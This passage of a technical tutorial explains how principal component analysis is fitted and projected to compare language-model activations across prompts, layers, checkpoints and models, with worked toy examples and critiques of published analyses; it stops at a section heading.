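# Shared principal component bases for comparing language model activations, and how projection can create apparent structure

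## Activations, principal components and the reason for a common set of axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that replaces data's many coordinates with a few new ones, chosen to keep as much of the variation as possible. Researchers use it to plot a neural network's internal state, which can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a simple recurrent network in 1991 and followed its hidden state as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers now do much the same with large language models, and often plot several sets of internal states (from different prompts, layers or stages of training) on one pair of axes to compare their positions.

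Such a plot shows the model's internal states along axes that the researcher determines by choosing which data go into the PCA and how to prepare them. An arc, or a gap between two clusters, could come from the model or from the axes, so interpreting any plot of this kind involves working out which features come from each.

### One question under two system prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

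$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other token positions. The MLP step then transforms each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the stream after attention's output has been added. So $h_\ell$ is the token's initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three models questions such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A researcher could ask this question twice and change only the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. The first system prompt could be "Respond as yourself" and the second an instruction to play a jester. Each system prompt defines a prompt condition, a group of inputs that share one deliberate difference. Asking more questions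 under each system prompt adds inputs to its group. Lu and colleagues used 240 questions and 275 roles, and wrote five system prompts for each role.

The researcher still has to decide which activations to keep. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used those at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The models it studied, variants of Qwen3, have 94 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so one prompt gives 385,024 numbers at that token. Lu and colleagues instead averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the model's response. If two prompts end in the same token, any difference between the activations there comes from the earlier text. An average over the response also reflects the words that the model went on to produce as jester.

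### How PCA finds its axes

The input to PCA is a table $X$ with one activation per row and one coordinate per column. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), the table has 4,096 columns. The first operation is to average the rows into a mean activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every row, which leaves a centred table $X_c$. With $n$ rows, the covariance matrix is

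$$S = \frac{1}{n-1} X_c^\top X_c.$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.

PCA then looks for the direction along which the data spread most. For a direction $a$ of length 1, the variance of the data along it is $a^\top S a$. Maximising this quantity while holding the length at 1 leads to the equation $Sa = \lambda a$, as the course notes of SOCR, a statistics teaching project at the University of Michigan, derive. The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, or PC1. PC2 has the most remaining variance among directions at right angles to PC1, and so on down. The score of activation $x$ on component $u_k$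 is its coordinate along that component:

$$t_k = (x - \mu)\cdot u_k.$$

The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total variance, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and the shares of several components add up. SOCR also proves that, among all planes through the mean, the same calculation finds the one with the smallest total squared distance to the data, which is the plane that PC1 and PC2 span.

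Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, so that the procedure is easy to follow by hand. The model answers two questions under the plain system prompt and the same two under the jester prompt. The mean of the four activations is (5, 3).

| Input | Activation | Minus the mean | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, plain | (7, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Question 2, plain | (6, 5) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
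| Question 1, jester | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| Question 2, jester | (3, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The squares in each centred column sum to 10, and the products across the columns sum to 8. Dividing by $n - 1 = 3$ gives a covariance matrix with 10/3 on the diagonal and 8/3 off it. Multiplying that matrix by (1, 1) gives (6, 6), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (2/3, −2/3), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3. Dividing each eigenvector by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length 1, and projecting the centred data onto these unit vectors gives the scores in the table. PC1 explains 6 of the total variance of 6⅔, or 90%, and separates the two system prompts. PC2 explains the other 10% and separates the two questions. Real activations are not guaranteed to split this cleanly, and a plot of two components leaves out thousands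 of others.

### Fitting a basis and projecting onto it

Running PCA on activations involves two operations, fitting and projecting, though papers often describe it as one. Fitting determines $\mu$ and the components from a set of data. Projecting uses the score formula to compute an activation's coordinates, whether or not that activation was included in the fit. For example, if a third system prompt gives the activation (6, 3) in the toy model, its centred form is (1, 0) and its scores are 0.71 and 0.71. It therefore lies between the two earlier groups on PC1, even though it was not used to determine the direction of PC1.

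In *Principal component analysis for designed experiments*, the biologist Tomokazu Konishi (2015) built a method for gene-expression experiments around this separation. He used data from the livers of rats exposed to one of three carcinogens, one of three nontoxic compounds or a control treatment. He fitted the axes to the group averages with one carcinogen left out, then projected that carcinogen's samples onto them. The first axis separated these samples from the nontoxic groups, as it did the samples from the other two carcinogens. This is decent evidence that the axis follows something the carcinogens share. However, Konishi had already selected the genes using a significance test that appears to have covered every group, so the omitted carcinogen may still have had some influence on the result.

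Lu and colleagues used the same two steps on language models. They averaged the activations for each role, fitted PCA to the resulting 377 to 463 vectors (the number depended on the model), and then projected the model's default Assistant responses onto the components. On PC1, the default lay 3% of the way in from the nearer end of the range that the roles covered. On the next nine components, it lay 27% to 50% of the way in. The fit excluded the default responses, so it did not cause their extreme position on PC1.

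Explained variance also depends on whether it is measured on the data used to fit the components or on other data projected onto them later. For Lu and colleagues' role averages, between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance. When they projected 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of the persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6%. A high percentage from the fit is little evidence of how much variance the components capture in another dataset.

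*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) defines the score as the dot product of activation and component, without subtracting the mean first. This shifts every score on a component by the same constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between groups as long as the mean is handled the same way for all of them.

### Why separately fitted plots do not overlay

If the researcher instead fits PCA separately for each system prompt and overlays the plots, the difference between the conditions disappears. In the toy example, the two plain activations have mean (6.5, 4.5) and differ only along (1, −1). This direction was PC2 in the joint fit but is now PC1, and the activations score 0.71 and −0.71 on it. The two jester activations have mean (3.5, 1.5), but their PC1 and scores are the same, so the two conditions coincide exactly in the overlaid plot. The plot no longer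 shows the difference that accounted for 90% of the variance in the joint fit, because each separate fit subtracted its own mean.

A second problem is that the sign of each component is arbitrary. If $u$ is an eigenvector then so is $-u$, with the same eigenvalue, and PCA has no rule for choosing between them. Gewers, Ferreira and colleagues (2018), in *Principal Component Analysis*, show four plots of one dataset of iris flowers, which are mirror images of each other and all equally correct. SOCR warns that the plot you get can depend on the algorithm, the software build or even the platform. A sign flip in one of the two toy fits would put question 1 under the plain prompt on top of question 2 under the jester prompt. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) describes a simple fix, which is to take the dot product of each component with a reference component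 and reverse the component's sign if the product is negative.

The order of the components is harder to repair. Components are numbered by how much variance they explain, and a different sample can change the ranking. *Ensemble Principal Component Analysis* (2023) refits PCA to many random resamples of one dataset, so it has to deal with components that rotate and trade places between resamples. *Seven confluence principles* notes that when two eigenvalues are exactly equal, any rotation of the two components within their common plane is an equally good answer. If the eigenvalues are only nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the axes substantially. Landy (2026), in *A Scale Invariance Property of PCA*, found that as the measurement scale changes gradually, the $k$-th largest component always evolves into the $k$-th largest. But in a special case two eigenvalues appear to cross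 and the two components abruptly swap orientation, so "PC1" refers to perpendicular directions just before and just after that point.

Separate PCAs can also produce different planes, and flipping or relabelling the axes can't correct that. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* reports a separate PCA of gene-expression data from each of five laboratories. The first component separated male from female samples every time, but the second was different for each laboratory. The difference was more extreme in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, where Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded the same neurons in two monkeys while the animals prepared a reach and while they made it. The top ten components from the preparation period captured very little of the variance during movement, and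 vice versa. The two sets of directions were closer to perpendicular than sets drawn at random from the space of the recorded activity would be.

Elsayed and colleagues measured this with an alignment index, which *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* writes as

$$\mathrm{ai}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U_B^\top \Sigma_A U_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(U_A^\top \Sigma_A U_A)}.$$

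Here $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the data in condition A, and $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold the top $k$ components from each condition as columns. The index is the variance of A that B's components capture, divided by the variance that A's own components capture. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on $k$, and it is always 1 when $k$ equals the full number of dimensions. An alternative is to measure the angles between the subspaces that the two sets of components span. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) compares separately fitted subspaces in vision networks by their smallest angle, $\theta = \arccos \sigma_{\max}(U_A^\top U_B)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ denotes the largest singular value. The smallest angle can overstate how similar two subspaces are, since it is zero for two planes that share a line even if they are otherwise perpendicular.

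Konishi (2012), in *Principal Component Analysis for Experiments*, concluded that components from different studies cannot be compared, because their scales and directions differ. The usual remedy is a shared basis, in which the researcher centres every condition on one mean and projects it onto one set of components. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) jointly centred 5,000 activations from before and after an edit to a model, reduced them with one 50-component PCA, and then made one fit of UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing data in two dimensions. For the "hallucinating" persona, the plot showed the target prompts and their matched counterparts moving together after the edit. Centring the before and after activations separately would have removed any such common shift. The drawback of a shared basis is that its axes depend on every group in the fit and on how heavily each one counts.

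### Trajectories over layers, turns and training

Many of these plots join the points with a line to show a trajectory, which is an ordered series of activations or outputs. The order may run over layers, over the tokens or turns of a conversation, or over training checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training). The lines look much the same in all these cases, but a reader can infer quite different things from each.

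A trajectory across layers follows one computation from start to finish, with the input and the model's weights fixed. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or to lie. The two trajectories for a single statement began close together and separated at around layer 9. The axes were differences between group averages, such as honest minus lying, rather than principal components. A separate measurement in the full residual stream makes the result more convincing: at around the same layer, the direction that distinguishes true from false statements under the lying prompt began to turn away from its counterpart under the honest prompt. Each point in a layer trajectory includes everything the earlier layers added, so neighbouring points are related by construction. A layer trajectory also needs one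 basis for all the layers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fitted PCA independently at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33. This is reasonable because it used the plots only as illustrations, but a line from one of those panels to the next would have no meaning.

During a conversation, a model's weights stay fixed while its input grows. Lu and colleagues followed simulated conversations of up to 15 turns along an axis from the average role to the default Assistant, which is close but not identical to their PC1. Conversations about coding stayed near the Assistant end, while therapy-like and philosophical ones moved away. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position well ($R^2$, the share of variance predicted, was 0.53 to 0.77) but the change from the previous turn poorly (0.10). This suggests that the model's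 position depends on the conversation's subject matter at least as much as on any momentum inside the model, though the user's messages also depend on what the model said earlier.

When comparing training checkpoints, a researcher can instead hold the inputs fixed while the weights change. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares a transformer's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, at step 0 and after 500,000 steps of training. The random initial embeddings show no structure, while the trained ones fall into groups, with different groupings visible in different pairs of components. Such a comparison gives evidence about what the model learned, but not about the order of operations within a single pass. Axes fitted only to the final checkpoint favour the directions used by the trained model, so an early checkpoint whose variance lies in other directions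 can look like a featureless blob.

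## Fitting one basis to several prompt conditions

Changing which activations are used to fit a shared basis, or how many come from each prompt condition, can move the difference between two conditions from PC1 to a later component that is rarely plotted.

### How sample sizes change the axes

Suppose a researcher pools activations from several prompt conditions, and condition $g$ supplies a fraction $\pi_g$ of the rows. Let $\mu_g$ be the mean of that condition, $S_g$ the covariance within it and $\mu$ the mean of all the rows. Each centred activation is the sum of two parts:

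$$x-\mu = (x-\mu_g) + (\mu_g-\mu).$$

The covariance is the average of this vector times its own transpose. Within each condition the deviations $x-\mu_g$ sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$S = \sum_g \pi_g S_g + \sum_g \pi_g(\mu_g-\mu)(\mu_g-\mu)^\top.$$

(This version divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which rescales every eigenvalue equally and doesn't affect the components.) The first sum is the average spread within the conditions, for example between different questions. The second is the spread of the condition means. For two conditions whose means differ by a vector $d$, the second sum simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top$, which shrinks as the split moves away from 50/50.

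Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and two conditions each have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Their means are equal on the first axis and 4 apart on the second. If both conditions have the same number of samples, each condition's mean is 2 away from the overall mean, which adds 4 to the pooled variance along the second axis. The pooled variance is then 1 + 4 = 5 along the second axis and 4 along the first, so the second axis is PC1 and separates the conditions.

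If 90% of the rows instead come from one condition, the overall mean lies 0.4 from the mean of the larger group and 3.6 from that of the smaller one. The difference between the means then adds only 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44 to the variance along the second axis, which totals 2.44, and that axis becomes PC2. The two conditions now coincide on PC1, although the activations come from the same distributions as before and only the sampling has changed. PC1's share of the variance even rises, from 56% to 62%. The axes switch order at a 75/25 split, where both have variance 4.

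The teaching chapter *PCA* shows the effect of sampling on real data, using three floral traits from two subspecies of the plant *Clarkia xantiana*. With 45 plants of each subspecies, PC1 explained 84.6% of the variance. With 45 of one and 3 of the other, it explained 73.0% or 56.0%, depending on which subspecies was rare. The formula predicts a fall, since $\pi(1-\pi)$ drops from 0.25 to about 0.06 in both cases. The gap between 73.0% and 56.0% must come from differences in spread within the subspecies or from chance variation in the three-plant samples.

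The simplest remedy is to give each condition the same total weight, either by subsampling or by replacing $\pi_g$ with $1/G$ for $G$ conditions. Equal weighting is still a choice, because if five of six conditions are rewordings of one persona, that persona is counted five times.

Another option is to ignore the order of the components. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pools sentences in two languages, subtracts one mean per layer and keeps 150 components. It then selects the component with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by the groups' typical standard deviation. In the example above, Cohen's d is 4 on the second axis and 0 on the first whatever the split, so this rule would select the right axis in both samples. However, the largest of 150 effect sizes tends to be somewhat inflated, and if a difference is spread over several components, any one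 of them captures only part of it.

### What each choice of rows makes visible

Pooling every activation keeps both sums in the formula, so the axes also reflect variation that has nothing to do with the prompts. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) uses 653 messages, each written in six matched framings, including a plain one, a clinical note and a request for guidance. In its PCA plots the framings only partly separated, though in Mistral-7B the clinical notes were visibly apart. Wording is a more plausible reason than sample size, because each framing had the same number of prompts. The example of a clinical note describes a "patient" in the third person, while the other examples use the first person. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the prompts scored 0.89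 to 0.94 at predicting the style of the model's response.

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture when it fitted PCA to original texts together with variants that preserved or changed their meaning. Differences in meaning appeared in the directions that should have held only irrelevant variation, much more than they did with a method that used the labels. This is unsurprising, since PCA does not use labels.

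A researcher can fit the basis on one reference condition, using only that condition's $S_g$, and project the other conditions onto it. The axes then stay fixed as new conditions are added, which is convenient for a growing project. However, they may be unrelated to how the conditions differ. In the two-axis example, the conditions coincide on the reference condition's PC1. More generally, a shift along a direction with little variance under the reference prompt will appear in a late component, so overlap on the first two components is weak evidence that a new prompt changed nothing.

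Fitting the basis to condition averages, as Lu and colleagues did with their roles, removes most of the variation within conditions. An average of $n_g$ independent activations still has noise with covariance $S_g/n_g$, but this is small when $n_g$ is large. Each average has equal weight in the fit, regardless of how many activations went into it, unless the researcher adds weights.

Averages can reveal differences that are hard to see in individual points. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after another, then averaged its activations on test questions about each dataset. In their plot, the six averages lay close to a straight line in the order of training. The horizontal axis was the average difference between the first and last datasets, and PCA supplied only the vertical axis. This choice partly determines where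 the two ends fall, but not the order of the four datasets between them. They also set the horizontal axis using only two of their four fine-tuning runs, and the other two runs showed the same pattern. Individual activations overlapped substantially in the plots, but they still carried information about training order, since a linear classifier could distinguish the first dataset from the last with over 90% accuracy.

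Fitting on differences from a baseline is less of a separate design than it looks. If the researcher subtracts the same baseline $b$ from every condition average and PCA then centres the rows, the baseline cancels:

$$(\mu_g-b)-(\bar\mu-b)=\mu_g-\bar\mu,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the unweighted mean of the condition averages. The components are exactly those of the averages themselves. The baseline makes a difference only if the researcher skips the centring, rescales the differences or subtracts a separate baseline for each question. Separate baselines are useful, because they remove whatever a question contributes equally under both prompts. But with only one condition and its baseline, centring these per-question differences also removes their mean, which is the average effect of the prompt.

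Subtracting each condition's own mean before pooling removes the second sum in the covariance formula, so the components describe only the variation within conditions. This is useful for testing whether a model arranges questions in the same way under two system prompts, but it hides the shift between the prompts, just as separate fits do. *PRISM* (2026) applies the same idea to layers. It subtracts each layer's mean and divides by a single number for that layer's scale, then fits one PCA to all the layers, so that differences in their typical position and size don't dominate the components. A researcher can also fit the components to separately centred data and then project the activations using one shared mean. The projections then still show the condition means, even though those means didn't influence the axes.

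For the two-axis example, the choices work out as follows:

| Data in the fit | PC1 with a 50/50 split | PC1 with a 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | Second axis, conditions separate | First axis, conditions overlap |
| One reference condition | First axis, conditions overlap | First axis, conditions overlap |
| The two condition averages | Second axis, conditions separate | Second axis, conditions separate |
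| All activations, each condition centred on its own mean | First axis, conditions overlap | First axis, conditions overlap |

### Three maps built from averages

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player samples the buttons for several rounds before naming the biased one. The researchers recorded activations from gpt-oss-20b in 50 games at low reasoning and 50 at high reasoning. For each round and choice, they averaged the activations over the games in which the model made that choice, because they expected a PCA of individual games to obscure the round-to-round structure. With 16 rounds and 4 choices, each fit had 64 rows of 2,880 numbers. PC1 explained 27.8% of the variance under low reasoning and 19.6% under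 high reasoning, and the top four components together explained about 64% and 61%.

The high and low reasoning settings each have their own fitted basis, so their trajectory plots don't share axes. The main comparison doesn't depend on the plots, since it uses distances to each choice's average activation in all 2,880 dimensions. In the example game, the evidence shifted from button C to button A around round 11. Under high reasoning, the nearest average stopped being C's in round 12 and was A's from round 14 onward. Under low reasoning, it remained C's throughout. This is consistent with the behavioural model fitted to the choices, but it comes from only one game.

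Guiomar and colleagues also interpret the more even spread of variance under high reasoning as a sign of richer dynamics, but noise could produce the same pattern. The 64 averages count equally even though they are computed from different numbers of games (12.5 on average). If the model rarely chose some buttons in some rounds, the corresponding averages would be noisy, and that noise would also spread the variance more evenly.

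It is unclear whether a shared fit would have worked here. Linear probes that predicted the choice well under one setting had an $R^2$ near zero or below under the other. Guiomar and colleagues take this to mean that choices occupy different subspaces in the two settings. A constant offset between the settings could have the same effect, since $R^2$ falls when all predictions are wrong by the same amount. Centring each setting on its own mean before swapping the probes would help distinguish these explanations.

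Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used activation differences instead. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each of six contrasts, such as "Your answer will be scored for correctness" against "A friend is asking you this casually". They averaged the differences for each contrast and ran PCA on the six means. Across five models, PC1 explained between 68.0% and 96.9% of the variance, and they interpret it as a general signal that the prompt has been modified. Yet the probes they trained to recognise each contrast were nearly perpendicular. The largest cosine between any two was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They conclude that the six contrasts correspond to separate internal states.

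The "prompt modified" interpretation fits the design poorly. Both prompts in a pair carry an added framing, so any effect of merely modifying the prompt should largely cancel in the difference. The sixth component also explained 0.0% of the variance in all four models with a full breakdown, which is what centring six rows would produce. If Li and colleagues did centre them, they subtracted whatever the six differences had in common, and PC1 would then be the direction in which the differences vary most. PC1 could reflect one signal present in unequal amounts, or a single contrast with a much larger effect than the rest.

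The small cosines are also less informative than they seem. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Li and colleagues took each probe from the layer where it worked best (layer 4 for computational effort and layer 6 for evaluation awareness in Qwen3-14B), so some of the cosines compare directions from different layers. On the other hand, a dominant PC1 doesn't show that the six contrasts are the same, because PCA ranks directions by variance and a probe can use a small difference if it is consistent.

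*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) compares activations from Qwen 3.5 0.8B under eight emotional framings. The model received coding tasks that were impossible as stated, followed by feedback in one of the framings, with 20 runs for each. Usman averaged the last-token activations at the final layer for each framing, subtracted the calm average from the other seven, and scaled the differences to length 1. PC1 of these unit vectors explained 59.5% of the variance and PC2 another 16.8%. PC1 had a cosine of 0.951 with the direction from the average of curiosity and encouragement to the average of pressure, threat and shame, so it looks like a division between positive and negative emotions.

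However, that line comes from five of the seven vectors that also determined PC1, so some agreement is built in. Usman chose the labels after the fact and calls them descriptive rather than confirmatory. Scaling the vectors to length 1 also removes the size of each effect, so the urgency difference, with an original length of 41.0, and the pressure difference, with 24.1, count equally in this map.

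Usman also draws the calm framing at the map's origin, because its difference from itself is zero. This is a mistake, because centring puts the average of the seven vectors at the origin, so calm belongs at minus that average. The two positions match only if the average has no component in the plotted plane, so distances from calm on the map could be quite misleading.

Usman also reports cosines, which don't depend on the PCA, between the framings' differences from calm. The cosine was 0.957 for approval and urgency, and −0.252 for curiosity and urgency. The right comparison for these values is about 0.5, not zero, because all the differences share a baseline. If the framings had no effect, each average would equal the same mean plus independent noise of some typical length $e$. Two differences from calm would both contain calm's noise, so their dot product would be about $e^2$ and their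 squared lengths about $2e^2$, which gives a cosine of about 0.5. Both values are far from this, which suggests real effects, although noise concentrated in a few directions would scatter the cosines widely.

### How few rows limit a map

After centring, $n$ rows span at most $n-1$ dimensions, however many numbers each row contains, so seven vectors have at most six components. If the vectors were all equally far apart, each component would explain 16.7% of the variance, and any two would explain a third. With six rows, each would explain 20%, and with 64 rows, 1.6%. Usman's PC1 explains 59.5%, well above an even share. The other five components explain the remaining 40.5%, which would be 8.1% each if split evenly, and PC2 explains about twice that. The seven framings therefore have some structure, but two components explaining 76.3% of the variance is much less impressive than it would be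 with thousands of rows.

A map with one row per condition also has no spread within conditions, so the reader can't tell whether two conditions differ more than two repeats of the same condition would. A single unusual framing can determine an axis, which the researcher could check by refitting with each condition left out in turn. Seven points can also be split into two groups in 63 ways, and several of those splits would probably have an interpretation that sounds meaningful.

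Keeping several rows per condition allows better tests. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) uses only 21 rows of 4,096 numbers, but they include one for each of the same seven prompts under three versions of a model. A classifier using three principal components correctly identified the version for every held-out prompt.

PCA can also be fitted to many averages. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected concepts at different positions in a prompt and, at each layer, fitted PCA to 1,000 averages, one for each combination of concept and position. The points formed ten clusters by position. In all three model families, the clear separation appeared within a single layer, where a clustering algorithm also became much more accurate. Because PCA was fitted separately at each layer, the plots for different layers don't share axes.

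### Separating condition from time with demixed PCA

Averaging over questions or trials does not remove other sources of variance. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Trajectories*, averaged electrical brain recordings from 106 people who moved or imagined moving one hand, and fitted one PCA to all the averages. Three components explained 70.3% of the variance, but the difference between left and right hands depended heavily on PC3. The PCA's input included every time point, so the earlier components could mostly reflect changes over time that all the conditions shared. The same can happen when a researcher pools activations from many layers or token positions of a language model.

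Demixed PCA deals with this by using the labels. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed the current version for recordings of neurons. Applied to activations with a token position $t$ and a prompt condition $c$, it would first split the centred data into

$$X = X_t + X_c + X_{\text{noise}}.$$

Each column of $X$ is one activation. $X_t$ replaces each activation with the average over all conditions at its position. $X_c$ is each condition's average at that position minus $X_t$, and $X_{\text{noise}}$ is everything else. With equal numbers of activations for every combination of condition and position, the three parts are uncorrelated and their covariances add up to the covariance of $X$. This extends the split of variance into within-condition and between-condition parts.

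For each labelled part $X_\phi$, the method finds a decoder $D_\phi$ and an encoder $F_\phi$ that minimise

$$\lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X\rVert^2.$$

The decoder compresses the full data into a few scores, and the encoder reconstructs only the part in question, $X_\phi$, from them. Variance from the other parts counts as error, so the condition scores contain as little of the time course as possible. Ordinary PCA reconstructs all of $X$ and uses the same axes in both steps. To compute the closed-form solution, the researcher regresses $X_\phi$ on $X$ to get a matrix $A$, runs PCA on the fitted values $AX$ and keeps the leading directions $U$. The encoder is then $U$ and the decoder is $U^\top A$.

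Kobak and colleagues applied demixed PCA to four datasets from monkeys and rats. Components that were the same in every condition accounted for 65% to 90% of the signal variance, which helps explain why ordinary PCA had shown mostly changes over time. The demixed components captured almost as much variance as ordinary ones and largely separated stimulus from decision.

The method needs discrete labels and data for every combination of them. In one experiment, rats made essentially no mistakes with pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those odours out of the fit for lack of error trials. The additive split also fails when combinations have unequal numbers of trials, which they correct by giving every combination the same weight. Because the regression can overfit, they add a penalty on large coefficients and set its strength by cross-validation. Fitting language model activations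 with thousands of coordinates and a handful of prompts would need at least as much care. Some data can't be demixed at all, because the main directions for two labels coincide.

Demixed axes for different labels also don't have to be perpendicular. Kobak and colleagues found that 38 of 277 pairs of encoder axes for different labels clearly weren't. Plotting a condition component against a time component as if their axes were perpendicular can therefore distort distances.

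Because the method searches for the structure that the labels describe, it also needs a comparison with data without that structure. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applied the method to language-model embeddings of two kinds of narrative, the Cinderella story and descriptions of a routine. It compared their shared temporal pattern against 500 permutations, which broke the match in timing between the two kinds but kept the order within each.

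### Common and contrastive components

Common principal components are another way to prevent the condition means from determining the axes. Flury proposed the model in 1984, as *Unconstrained representation of orthogonal matrices with application to common principle components* (2019) recounts. It assumes that the covariance within each condition has the form

$$\Sigma_g = U\Lambda_g U^\top,$$

where all conditions share the axes in $U$ but each has its own variances in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_g$. In the two-axis example, the common components are the two original axes at any sampling ratio. The condition means play no part in the fit, so a researcher who wants to compare positions has to project with one shared mean afterwards.

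The model could fit even the nearly perpendicular directions that Elsayed and colleagues found in motor cortex, because an axis can have a large variance in one condition and almost none in the other. For the same reason, ranking the components by variance can give a different order in each condition. According to *Cross-study analyses of microbial abundance using generalized common factor methods* (2023), a researcher can safely drop the later components only if their variances are small in every group.

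Exactly equal axes are still a strong assumption. *A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation* (2008) proposes a model in which the axes are similar but not identical, and reanalyses Flury's skull measurements from four populations of voles. The standard algorithm is also slow beyond five dimensions, according to a report cited by Browne and McNicholas in *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions* (2013), which offers faster algorithms. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) has brought the method into machine learning, but with activations of 4,096 numbers a researcher would probably have to reduce the dimensions first.

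Contrastive PCA looks for directions that vary a lot in a target dataset and little in a background dataset. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) introduced it, and *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) writes the objective as ordinary PCA on a difference of covariances. With $\alpha$ for the weight on the background, the method finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises

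$$v^\top (C_{\text{target}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{background}})\, v.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the method is PCA on the target. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it allows only directions in which the background doesn't vary.

Contrastive PCA can recover the separation between conditions in the 90/10 sample from earlier. If the target is the pooled sample and the background is the larger condition alone, the first axis scores $4-4\alpha$ and the second, which separates the conditions, scores $2.44-\alpha$. The second axis ranks higher once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.52. But if the target is the smaller condition alone and the researcher centres each dataset on its own mean, the two covariances are identical. Both axes then score zero at $\alpha=1$, and the method does not detect the difference between the conditions.

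Different values of $\alpha$ can also reveal different structure in the same target, so a researcher can pick the most attractive plot. Some later methods in the review *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) use an explicit statistical model instead. In one of them, the target's covariance is $SS^\top + WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$ and the background's is $SS^\top + \sigma^2 I$, where $S$ holds the shared directions and $W$ those specific to the target. Under that model, subtracting the background's covariance with $\alpha=1$ leaves exactly $WW^\top$.

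## Comparing models whose activation spaces do not match

A shared basis needs all the activations in one table whose columns mean the same thing in every row. Activations from two independently trained models don't meet this condition. Often the number of columns differs too. The residual stream has 3,584 coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 in Phi-4.

Equal widths don't solve the problem, because the coordinates of a residual stream are largely arbitrary. Suppose a researcher multiplies everything that the layers write to the stream by a rotation matrix $Q$, and multiplies every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$ to compensate. Each reading is then

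$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

so the outputs stay the same while all the activations rotate. (This is exact only after folding the normalisation steps' own weights into $W$.) Two training runs that start from different random weights will generally end up with different coordinates.

In the earlier toy example, the centred activations were (2, 1) and (1, 2) under the plain prompt and (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) under the jester prompt. Suppose a second model computes the same thing with every vector rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (−1, 2), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (1, −2). Within each model, PC1 explains 90% of the variance and separates the two system prompts. If the researcher pools the eight rows, the squares in each column sum to 20 and the products of the two columns sum to zero. The pooled variance is therefore equal in every direction and there is no unique PC1, although the two models differ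 only in their coordinates. In real models the means usually differ too, and the first component of a pooled fit may just separate the models.

The main workarounds are to rotate one model's activations onto the other's, to replace each activation with its similarities to the same model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, or to keep the spaces separate and compare how the same prompts score in each. A researcher can also compare the models' outputs. Two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens, so their outputs already share coordinates. However, similar outputs don't imply similar activations.

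### Fine-tuned versions of one model

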